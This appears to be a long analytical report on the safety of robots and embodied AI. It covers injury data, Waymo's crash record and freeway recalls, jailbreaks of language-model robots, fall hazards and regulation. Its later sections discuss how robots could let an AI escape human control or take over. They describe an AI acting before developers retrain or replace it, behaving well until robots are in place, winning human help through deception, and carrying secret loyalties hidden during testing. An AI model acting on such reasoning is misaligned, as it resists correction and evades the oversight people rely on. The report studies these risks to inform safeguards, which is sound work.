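The economic risks are lost jobs, inequality and concentrated power. Unlike the other risks, they would come mostly from robots that work well. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that each extra industrial robot per 1,000 American workers had cut the share of people with jobs by 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.4%. Those robots were mostly ordinary programmed machines, and robots that can do more jobs might have a larger effect.

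Social risks include discrimination, unclear responsibility and unhealthy attachment. Moxie, an $800 companion robot for children, depended on its maker's cloud servers. When the company ran out of money in December 2024, it warned families that the robots would soon stop working, and some parents filmed their children crying at the news.

This taxonomy is useful for finding gaps in the law, but it doesn't show how likely or serious each risk is, even though the risks it covers range from a spilled glass of milk to a coup carried out with robots.

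### Injuries from factory robots and humanoids

Factory robots kill few people. Larry Layne, a researcher at the US government's workplace-safety institute, found 41 robot-related deaths in the United States from 1992 to 2017. That is about 1.6 a year, out of around 5,000 fatal work injuries. In most cases, a robot running under its own power struck the worker, often during maintenance.

The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm* describes a non-fatal case from 2019, based on a US government record. An employee troubleshooting a laser entered the machine and closed its interlocked door, and the robot arm then struck them. An interlock normally stops a machine when the door opens, so it does little to protect someone who has closed the door from the inside.

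Robots can also raise injury rates without touching anyone, by changing the work left to people. In 2020 the news organisation Reveal found from Amazon's internal records that serious injuries were about 50% more common in warehouses with robots, where people had to work faster. A later academic study by Gordon Burtch and colleagues found 40% fewer severe injuries in Amazon's robotic warehouses but 77% more minor ones. The findings probably differ partly because Reveal also counted injuries that led only to lighter duties.

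There are reports of incidents involving humanoid robots, but no injury rates. *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We've Ever Seen* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Chinese robot that hit a wall while training for a competition, fell on its back and gave off a shower of sparks. In November 2025, Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at Figure AI, sued the company. He alleged that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull and that a malfunctioning one had cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure AI denied the claims and said it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance.

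An Arizona parking attendant has sued a food delivery robot company, alleging that a Starship robot knocked her down in 2023, according to KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026). *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* (Cortright, 2026) reports that a New Jersey cyclist also plans to sue Uber and a robot company over another alleged collision.

Even a perfect record would prove little about humanoids so far. Suppose that 40,000 of them have each run for 500 hours, or 20 million hours in total. American workers suffer about 3.5 deaths a year per 100,000 full-time jobs, which is 3.5 per 200 million hours. If running a humanoid for an hour were exactly as deadly as an hour of average work, the expected number of deaths would be

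3.5 × 20 million / 200 million = 0.35

The most likely number would therefore be zero, even though the robots were no safer than an ordinary job.

### Waymo's crash record and its recalls

Driverless cars have travelled far enough for a meaningful comparison. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. By its own count, its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, whoever was at fault, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas:

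1 − 0.67 / 3.77 ≈ 82% fewer

That comes to 841 fewer injury crashes. Waymo also reports 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or a death.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, checked Waymo's safety record independently. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers had, over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It also reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind a person would normally report to the police. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates for these crashes as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

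Two organisations with different methods therefore found almost the same reduction in injuries, which is good evidence that Waymo's cars are safer on the streets they use. However, they drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). Deaths are also too rare to compare on their own. Americans average a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so 271 million miles of ordinary driving would involve only about three.

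The figures for human drivers in Waymo's comparison exclude freeways, where its cars had problems in late 2026. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recorded eight incidents involving closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. In a separate incident, a Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder to overtake police who were holding back traffic.

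On 11 November California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). In May, Waymo had paused freeway driving in several cities to improve how the cars handled construction zones. After the ban it stopped freeway driving nationwide. It had offered freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

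Later that month Waymo issued two recalls, each of which seems to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerned the closed lanes, and the remedy for now is to keep the cars off freeways. The other concerned cars that didn't stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Rivers reported on 30 November that Waymo was still working on a fix.

Waymo says that the freeway incidents involved no injuries or collisions, so they wouldn't appear in a count of injury crashes. But driving into a construction zone is very dangerous even if the car misses the workers. The crash record and the ban are therefore compatible. Waymo's cars seem to avoid ordinary collisions much better than people do, yet they mishandle some unusual situations that most drivers manage easily. The cars also share their faults, so California couldn't single out the unsafe ones the way police can stop one careless driver.

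### Why a harmless sentence can become a harmful act

AI companies train chatbots to refuse plainly harmful requests. This training is less useful in a robot, because the danger often depends on the physical situation. "Bring me the pan" sounds harmless, but carrying out the request is dangerous if the pan is full of boiling oil and a toddler is in the way. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives four reasons why a correct instruction can still lead to an unsafe act.

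Language leaves out force, friction and timing. A robot can follow the instruction "hand me the scissors" exactly and still move too fast, with the blades pointing forwards.

The same action can also be safe in one situation and dangerous in another. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The car hit her and stopped, then pulled over to the side of the road, as a car normally should after a crash, but she was underneath it and was dragged about six metres. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to change the software.

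Small errors can grow as they pass from one part of the system to the next. If the camera system's estimate of a cup's position is wrong and the planning software treats it as exact, the arm may move at full speed when it should slow down and look again. Steps that are safe on their own can also be dangerous in combination. A robot can safely put a tea towel on a cold hob or switch on a hob to heat soup, but doing both on the same hob could start a fire.

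Ma and colleagues conclude that checking an action once, before the robot carries it out, can't guarantee safety. That seems right, but limits on speed and force still protect people whatever the robot was instructed to do. These limits are why a robot vacuum rarely hurts anyone, even when it makes a mistake. However, they also prevent a robot from lifting a person, because that takes enough force to injure someone.

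AI systems did poorly on the best-known tests of their judgement about physical danger, though these tests are now old. SafeAgentBench, published in December 2024, gave AI planners 750 tasks in a simulated home, many of them hazardous. The most cautious planner refused only about 10% of the hazardous tasks that were described in detail. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark, from 2025, draws some of its scenarios from hospital injury reports. The best system agreed with people's judgements 84.3% of the time when it was given a written set of rules.

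Current models would probably do much better on both. But neither result shows whether a real arm would carry a hot pan safely, which takes more than recognising that the pan is hot. Perlo and colleagues count the lack of reliable safety tests for embodied AI among the most important gaps in policy.

### Security flaws in robots on sale

Researchers have bypassed the safeguards of robots that run on language models. In 2024 a team that included Alexander Robey reported success with every harmful task it tried on three robots, including a four-legged model that Unitree sells.

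Ordinary software flaws could be worse, because an attacker who controls the motors doesn't need to persuade the AI of anything. In September 2025, security researchers disclosed a flaw in several of Unitree's four-legged robots and humanoids. It could give someone nearby full control of a robot, and the attack could then spread to others within range. Unitree said it had fixed most of the problems. The same month, the security company Alias Robotics reported that Unitree's G1 humanoid sent sensor and status data to servers in China every five minutes without notifying its operator.

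Carmakers have already had to deal with hacking that could cause physical harm. In 2015 researchers took remote control of a Jeep on a highway, and Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. A United Nations regulation now sets cybersecurity requirements for cars in many countries. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will impose broader duties on most connected products, including many robots, but its main requirements don't apply until December 2027. By then, many homes may have robots that their makers no longer update.

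### Robots that fall when the power goes off

The usual way to make a dangerous machine safe is to cut its power. When someone presses the emergency stop on a factory arm, brakes lock the joints and the arm stays where it is. A two-legged robot has to keep adjusting its joints to stay upright, so cutting the power can make it fall on the person who pressed the button.

Treating the robot as a rigid pole that tips over from its feet gives a rough idea of the danger. The top of the pole hits the ground at

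speed = √(3 × g × height) = √(3 × 9.8 × 1.7) ≈ 7 metres per second

for a robot 1.7 metres tall, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. That is about 25 km/h, with perhaps 60 kilograms of metal behind it. A robot whose knees fold will land more gently, and its maker can program it to crouch before the power goes off. But then the motors and software have to keep working during an emergency, and they may be what caused it.

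According to IEEE (2025), the engineers' professional body, most robot standards don't deal with this problem because they assume machines that are fixed in place or stable when standing still. BSI, which develops British standards, describes a gap in the existing rules for robots that have to balance. The standard for driverless factory trucks excludes them, the one for industrial robots doesn't cover the risks of moving around, and the one for service robots doesn't apply in industry.

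ISO, the international standards body, is writing a standard for these robots, ISO 25785-1, which was still a committee draft in mid-2026. Novanta, a supplier taking part in the project, says the project began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would mean publication around mid-2028. DIN, the German standards body, lists a European version of the same draft.

The new standard will cover only workplaces that keep the public out. It wouldn't apply to a humanoid in a home or at a public show like the one where the G1 kicked a child, even though shops and public venues account for much of the recent growth in sales.

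Companies aren't waiting for the international safety standard for balancing robots to be finished. In September 2026 Agility unveiled a humanoid that it designed to work safely close to people, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). The robot may well be safe, but buyers don't yet have the finished standard to judge it by.

### The law in December 2026

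The EU has the broadest rules, but many have not taken effect. Its Machinery Regulation, passed in 2023, covers dangers such as faulty emergency stops and people getting trapped inside a machine, and it explicitly addresses machines whose behaviour changes as they learn. It applies from 20 January 2027, and until then robots sold in the EU come under a machinery directive from 2006. The AI Act's rules for AI safety components in machinery were originally due in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to a year.

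The Machinery Regulation forbids a machine from acting beyond its "defined task and movement space". This rule suits a welding arm better than a household humanoid, whose selling point is that it can do almost any task anywhere in the home.

Perlo and colleagues also object that the two laws contradict each other on records, because the Machinery Regulation requires makers to keep safety data for a year and the AI Act requires them to keep it for at least six months. This conflict looks easy to resolve, since a company that keeps the data for a year complies with both.

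European privacy law requires someone to take responsibility for personal data, but a person who walks past a delivery robot may not know who that is or how to opt out of being recorded.

Britain and Germany have each assigned legal liability for driverless cars. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, an authorised company is liable while the car drives itself. Germany holds the car's "keeper", roughly its owner, strictly liable for injuries when the car needs almost no human input. Neither arrangement covers care robots or humanoid robots in shops.

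In the United States, different agencies oversee roads, workplaces and consumer products, and none is clearly responsible for general-purpose robots. The workplace regulator has no standard specific to robots, and the consumer-safety agency generally acts after a product is on sale. The federal road-safety agency has proposed a programme, AV STEP, in which approved makers of driverless vehicles would share details of how they trained, tested and supervised the vehicles. Perlo and colleagues think AV STEP could be a model for other robots but say it is unclear who would run such a programme.

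### Testing before sale or lawsuits afterwards

Perlo and colleagues want governments to require robots to pass safety tests before the public can use them. A lawsuit can compensate someone for an injury but can't undo it, and a bystander never agreed to take the risk. Lawsuits also deter only companies that can pay. If a start-up has $5 million left and faces a $10 million award, the victim can collect only half, and a $100 million award would deter the start-up little more.

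The opposing argument is that existing product law is enough. Courts have dealt with robot injuries since the Williams case, and in many places a victim has to show that the product was defective but not that its maker was careless. Companies that expect to pay for injuries have a reason to prevent them, and their insurers will press them to do so. Early rules could also keep requiring tests made for designs that are obsolete two years later, and large companies can afford certification more easily than small ones.

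Defects are harder to prove in robots that learn, because the same robot can move differently on two runs in the same scene. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, let courts presume a defect when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove one. They also treat software as a product. Responsibility can still be hard to divide when one company built the robot, another updated the software and a third ran it. *Who Is Liable When an Autonomous Robot Makes a Dangerous Decision?* (Singh, 2026) argues for balancing the duties of makers, operators and regulators. Britain's rule for cars is simpler for the victim, because it names a responsible company before anything goes wrong.

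Mandatory tests have limits too. To show with 95% confidence that its robots cause fewer than one serious injury per million hours, a company would need to run them for about 3 million hours without a serious injury. That is 1,000 robots running for 3,000 hours each, and a software update could outdate the result. Tests before sale are much better at catching known hazards, such as falls, trapped fingers, lost connections and weak security.

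Waymo's recalls are weak evidence that existing law is enough for other robots. California was able to act two days after the last closed-lane incidents because driverless cars need a state permit and companies have to report their crashes. A humanoid robot in an American shopping centre generally needs no such permit.

In factories, where trained staff and an insured employer are responsible, product law and the standard for balancing robots, once finished, are probably enough. The case for mandatory tests is stronger in homes and public places. Requiring companies to report their robots' operating hours and any injuries would be a cheaper first step. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other driverless-car company published its mileage.

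## How a body changes the risk of losing control

People lose control of AI when it is working towards goals that nobody meant to give it and they can no longer switch it off or correct it. This differs from an accident, which ends when someone switches the robot off. The worst case is an AI takeover, in which AI systems hold lasting power over the world. Whether an AI would ever try this depends mostly on how developers train it, but robots could affect whether an attempt succeeded.

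The main argument that they would has three premises:

1. To stay in power, an AI has to keep its chips, power stations and data centres working.
2. At present that takes human hands.
3. Capable robots could do the work instead.

If all three are true, progress in robotics removes a current obstacle to a takeover. Coefficient Giving makes this argument and credits Cotra with the view that any durable takeover requires self-sufficient AI, meaning AI that needs no human labour. Cotra's claim in Planned Obsolescence is narrower. She writes that AIs would need to be self-sufficient before they killed everyone, but could plausibly rule the world while still relying on people for key physical tasks.

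### Would an AI have to survive its own takeover?

An AI that killed everyone today would also destroy itself, according to AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. People run the power plants and replace the parts that break. AI chips last about five to seven years, and each step in making new ones depends on a few companies scattered around the world. A data centre with 60,000 chips of mixed ages, each lasting six years, would lose about 10,000 a year. The electricity would probably fail long before those losses mattered.

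An AI might not care about its own survival. AI Impacts replies that an AI with long-term goals has to survive to pursue them, and that one without such goals has less reason to seize power. That reply covers most cases, but some goals need no further work once achieved. If an AI's overriding aim was to stop a rival system from ever running again, a world with no running computers would achieve it. AI Impacts also accepts that some people kill others and then themselves, so being intelligent doesn't rule out killing others and dying as a result.

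Even an AI of this kind would have to function for a while without people. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, describes his team's study of whether AI could cause human extinction. People are numerous and widely spread, and even a disease with a death rate of 99.99% would leave more than 800,000 alive. To kill everyone, an AI would therefore have to keep acting after society had begun to collapse. The team concluded that it would also need extinction as a goal, control of key physical systems, and the ability to win human help and hide what it was doing. But stored fuel and spare parts might keep some machines going for months, so acting during a collapse requires much less than full self-sufficiency.

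An AI might also act before it was secure, because waiting has risks of its own. Suppose it would have a 60% chance of success in ten years' time, but only a 5% chance of lasting that long before its developers retrained or replaced it. Then

chance of success if it waits = 0.05 × 0.60 = 3%

If an AI had a 4% chance of taking control today, it would do better to try now than to wait. Most such attempts would fail, but they could still do great damage.

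*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* gives the example of an AI that has to fetch coffee within five minutes. Taking over the world wouldn't help it do that if the takeover took longer than five minutes. By the same logic, a plan that depends on a decade of robot building makes sense only for an AI whose goals reach more than a decade ahead.

Finally, an AI could rule people instead of killing them. Occupying powers have often depended on workers who hated them. In 1944 Germany used more than 7 million foreign workers in its war economy, most of them forced, but it also had armed Germans to guard them. An AI without robots would need human guards, and would have to give them a reason to obey. Self-sufficiency is therefore a large advantage for an AI trying only to rule people, and close to a requirement for one trying to outlive them.

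### Could AI borrow human hands?

Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, argues that AIs could defeat humanity even if they had no bodies at first. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that the AIs want to do this and cooperate with one another. Using Cotra's 2020 estimates, he calculates that the computing power needed to train the first human-level AI could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year, over 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces, including reserves. Karnofsky compares the copies to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who can reach us only through the internet. The copies could earn money and pay people to act for them, or win their help through deception, threats or sincere promises.

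This is a good answer to anyone who thinks software can't cause physical harm, but the takeover it describes still depends on machines. Karnofsky's AIs use their human allies to get them. They obtain property with the allies' help, and then build factories, robots and military equipment there or take control of existing weapons.

The risk also depends on how many people the AI needs. AI Impacts argues that winning over everyone with the necessary skills, in many countries and of many political views, would be much harder than winning over a chosen few. In her debate with Lee, Cotra says that if the number of people AI depends on fell from her guess of tens of millions to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough.

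If one person in 10,000 would knowingly help an AI take over, the world would contain about 800,000 such people. That is plenty if the AI needs 1,000 helpers, but far too few if it needs 10 million. The AI would also need people with particular skills, and an industry with a million workers would have only about 100 willing helpers, probably not in the right jobs.

However, most of the people an AI depends on wouldn't have to know they were helping it. Power station workers do their jobs for the wage and don't know what each data centre does with the electricity. If an AI secretly gained control of a company or a government, millions of people would keep the AI running just by going to work. Its need for human labour would limit it only if people found out and stopped work together. Stopping would hurt them too, because the same grid powers hospitals and water pumps.

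### Starting again from scrap

Some people who write about AI risk think an AI could survive with very few robots. They imagine that everyone has died, leaving a human-level AI running on a single chip, powered by a solar panel and in control of two robots. The robots collect chips and panels from empty houses and data centres to run more copies of the AI, and they build more robots from scrap. Solar panels last for about 30 years, so the AI doesn't need to hurry. Eventually it makes new chips, using slower and simpler methods than today's because it has no competitors.

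The number of robots would grow only if each one helped to build more than one other before it wore out:

new robots per robot = working life / robot hours needed to build one

If a robot lasts 1,000 hours and takes 500 robot hours to build, each one can build two more before it wears out. If it takes 3,000 robot hours to build, three robots wear out building each new one, and soon none are left. Repairs would lengthen a robot's life. But clumsy robots working with salvaged parts might make each generation less precise than the last, and no robot today comes close to building another from old car parts.

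The amount of computing the AI needs is just as important. A rack of AI servers can draw about 100 kilowatts continuously, while a 400-watt solar panel averages perhaps 80 watts over day and night. One rack would therefore need about 1,250 panels, plus batteries. The scenario is much more plausible if a human-level AI can run on one or two chips.

Two robots is also an unrealistically low starting number, since makers already ship tens of thousands of humanoids a year, and future robots will be more capable. As robots spread, an AI might become able to survive without people well before the whole economy is automated. Trying this early would still be far riskier for the AI than waiting until the factories could run themselves.

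### Would anyone notice the robots?

Robots with excellent hands wouldn't immediately enable an AI to run its own supply chain. AI Impacts points out that most people have excellent hands and still couldn't run a chip plant. An AI would have to practise the thousands of skills in its supply chain to be sure it had them, and people could detect this practice much more easily than a lie about its goals. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* adds that people could see ordinary robot factories being built and attack them before they were finished.

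But this assumes that the practice would look suspicious. A chipmaker that wants to save time and money will pay to train AI in those skills. Robot factories will get planning permission, investors and probably public support from ministers. Governments might even create special zones for them, as in *AI 2027*. In her later post, Cotra expects this to end with every country relying on a fully automated military, and Planned Obsolescence describes takeover at that point as trivial if the AIs wanted it.

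Being able to see the robots therefore helps only if people are willing to act on what they see. They would have to act while the robots were still profitable and before armies depended on them.

The slow pace of construction is a more dependable protection. Binder estimates that energy production would take about four years to double for the first time, which would give people several years to discover that an AI was untrustworthy. Forethought warns that a faster industrial explosion could bring a takeover sooner, because many routes to takeover depend on new physical infrastructure.

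### Three routes compared

An AI seeking physical power could use people, robots that companies build for ordinary reasons, or tiny biological or artificial machines that copy themselves.

| Route | Speed | Visibility | Need for human cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired or persuaded people | could begin at once | low for a few people, high for millions | throughout |
| Robots built openly for commerce | years to decades | high, but looks like normal business | until the supply chain can run alone |
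| Biological or nanoscale machines | unknown, perhaps very fast once they exist | possibly very low | perhaps a few laboratory workers |

In theory, the tiny machines are the best option for the AI, because they could spread quickly and secretly and might soon need no human help. But nobody has shown that machines with the necessary abilities are possible. They would also be too small to carry the computing hardware that an advanced AI needs today, so the AI would still depend on data centres until it found another way to run.

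*AI-kills-everyone scenarios* also describes a slower path for readers who doubt that such machines, or vastly superhuman AI, will ever exist. An AI gains power in one country through human allies, builds a robot industry there, and only then attacks the rest of the world. The essay suggests that building this industry might take around a year. That looks far too short, since Tesla may need longer for a single robot line. The essay also says the hidden industry would have to grow to a size comparable to the world economy's. If it started at a thousandth of that size and doubled every year, the AI would have to hide it for about ten years. Rival AIs might take over other countries in the meantime.

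Commercial robots look like an AI's most worrying route to physical power over the next few decades. They require no secrecy or unproven science, and people pay for every step because each one is useful. An AI that wanted power could behave well until the machines were in place. Hiring people is the only route open now, and an AI could also use hired people to do whatever the robots couldn't.

### When soldiers can't refuse

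People could also use obedient robots to seize power. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to fight, officials to carry out policies and workers to keep the economy going, any of whom can refuse. In August 1991, for instance, officers of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days.

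If robots replaced soldiers, a commander would no longer need the soldiers' consent. A general strike would achieve little if machines could do the strikers' jobs, and a ruler who took power in a coup could even replace the supporters who had helped. A coup could succeed with less than a full army of robots. Forethought notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough when other forces did not intervene.

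Even if developers solve the problem of rogue AI, someone could still use robots to stage a coup, because a coup leader needs robots that do exactly what their commander wants. Forethought gives the example of a military that hurriedly buys robots during a crisis and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state. If nobody has decided which takes priority, the robots may obey an illegal order. Someone could also give them a secret loyalty, which they would hide during testing and act on later.

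Soldiers' ability to refuse orders is far from a reliable check. War on the Rocks, a military affairs website, describes the My Lai massacre of 1968, in which American soldiers killed hundreds of Vietnamese villagers. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, landed several times to help the villagers and challenged an officer's orders. He probably saved lives, but most of the soldiers on the ground did not refuse their orders.

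What human soldiers do provide is many separate chances for someone to object. Suppose each of 100 soldiers has a 5% chance of refusing an illegal order, independently of the others. The chance that at least one refuses is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

If 100 robots run the same software and it has a 5% chance of refusing an order, the chance that any of them refuses is only about 5%. Soldiers' refusals aren't independent either, because soldiers influence one another, and the rest may still obey after one refuses. But if the software does refuse, the commander loses all 100 robots at once, which almost never happens with soldiers.

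Anthropic is trying to build that kind of refusal into its AI model, Claude. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) tells Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate power grabs have always needed. Claude should refuse to help with one, even if Anthropic asks, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. This is a sensible rule, but a government or company that wanted obedient robots could train a model without it.

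Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that one person might control an army of 10 million drones, according to Business Today's *Misused AI could let a single leader control a 10-million drone army* (2026). The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that he accepts democracies can have legitimate uses for autonomous weapons but worries about too few "fingers on the button".

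The number of people needed to operate weapons could fall a long way before the weapons become fully autonomous. Ten million drones need 10 million operators if each person controls one, but only 10,000 if each person can supervise 1,000, and a ruler could select that many people for loyalty.

Forethought wants governments to buy military AI from several independent suppliers and to make sure that no single person can direct enough of it to stage a coup. It also wants rules requiring AI systems to follow the law, and checks for secret loyalties. The limit on any one commander seems the most useful, because it doesn't rely on anyone correctly judging an AI's intentions. A leader could try to abolish the limit, but would have to do so in public while human soldiers could still object.

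### Could bodies make AI easier to control?

Giving AI a body may also help people stay in control. Physical failures are hard to overlook, so robots could reveal bad goals or poor judgement while the damage is still small. A robot that ignores a stop command in a warehouse is much better evidence for a regulator than a worrying sentence in a log file. Cotra adds that an AI attempting a takeover in the near future would have to take steps to become more self-sufficient, and that people could watch for these steps. One example would be buying generators or robots through intermediaries.

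Karnofsky doubts that warnings would be enough. He compares the situation to a revolution, in which people mostly avoid hopeless attacks and then rise up quickly once they see a real chance. AIs that planned ahead would also behave well most of the time, and a few scattered incidents wouldn't persuade the world to give them up. His comparison applies best to AIs that can coordinate and conceal their plans. Robots run by less capable systems might still give useful warnings years earlier.

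**Chokepoints.** Robots also depend on parts that few companies can make. Coefficient Giving wants researchers to find out whether any components have only one producer and would be hard for others to replicate. People who controlled such a part could stop supplying it, but how soon this worked would depend on how long the robots lasted. A fleet of mixed ages would lose about a third of its robots in the first year if each lasted three years, but nearly all of them in the first month if each lasted a month. The durability that buyers want therefore weakens this safeguard. High profits would also weaken it by encouraging other companies to learn to make the part.

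If millions of households and small firms owned robots, no ruler could easily monopolise physical labour. A town whose robots could grow food and repair the water supply would be harder to starve into submission. But this works only if the owners control their machines. If one company can change the software in every robot overnight, wide ownership would do little to protect people from that company, or from an AI that has taken over its servers.

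Karnofsky similarly objects that a balance of power between companies and governments fails if their AIs cooperate with one another against people. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios* treats a robot in every home as one of the few alternatives to nanotechnology that would let an AI strike quickly and without warning. Wide ownership of robots probably reduces the danger from dictators but could increase the danger from AI unless the robots run different software and their owners can disconnect them.

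### Keeping AI dependent on people

Coefficient Giving also asks whether people could strengthen AI's reliance on them. The most drastic proposal is to keep AI out of bodies altogether. *Why Embodied AI Is the Red Line We Cannot Cross* argues that people will lose control of the world if a superintelligent AI can move around in it, so they must keep it contained and keep the ability to turn it off. A general ban today would mean giving up driverless cars, which seem to be safer than human drivers, and it would not stop an AI from hiring people. A ban limited to the most capable AI systems would mean giving up much less, but someone would have to decide which systems it covered and check which system was running each robot.

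A narrower policy would keep people essential in a few places, such as chip plants, power stations and the factories that make robots. This is hard because reserving a job for a person by law doesn't make the person necessary. Suppose a law requires a human engineer to restart a power station after a fault. An AI that was taking over would ignore the law, and if a robot could operate the same switches, the AI wouldn't need the engineer. The safeguard works only if the machines at the site can't do the job, so governments would have to restrict the robots or their training, as well as protect the workers.

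Keeping people in jobs at critical sites would cost little at first, since an economy that is 99% automated can still grow enormously. Paying 100,000 people $100,000 a year would cost $10 billion, about a ninth of TSMC's revenue in 2024. The cost would grow as everything else was automated, since production would increasingly have to wait for these workers. Some of their jobs would be dull or dangerous. Their employer would also gain a great deal of power, and a coup leader would know which people to threaten.

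Competition would then push companies and governments to abandon the policy. Cotra expects AI companies and their suppliers to race to automate their own production as soon as AI can do it, because that would be faster and cheaper. Countries could face even stronger pressure. Suppose two countries begin with equal industrial output, and the one that insists on human labour doubles its output every 18 months while the other doubles its output every year. After six years, the first has grown 16-fold and the second 64-fold. A government that feared its rival would find it hard to accept having an industry a quarter of the size to guard against a danger that might never appear.

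An international agreement could remove much of that pressure, and it would be easier to enforce than a ban on software because advanced chip plants are few, large and hard to hide. Inspectors would have more trouble confirming that the plants still needed human workers. They could ask a plant to run for a month without robots in certain roles, or without its human staff, and see what stopped, but owners would resist such expensive tests.

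The policy is most realistic as a temporary measure. Countries could agree to keep people necessary at a small number of sites until researchers had better evidence that the AI running everything else was trustworthy. Cotra's proposed count of the people AI can't do without would measure how much of the safeguard was left. Governments could tie stricter rules to that number, for example by requiring outside inspections once it fell below a million. Cotra warns against waiting until AI is obviously self-sufficient before putting alignment and control measures in place. A threshold of a million would trigger them while a strike could still work.
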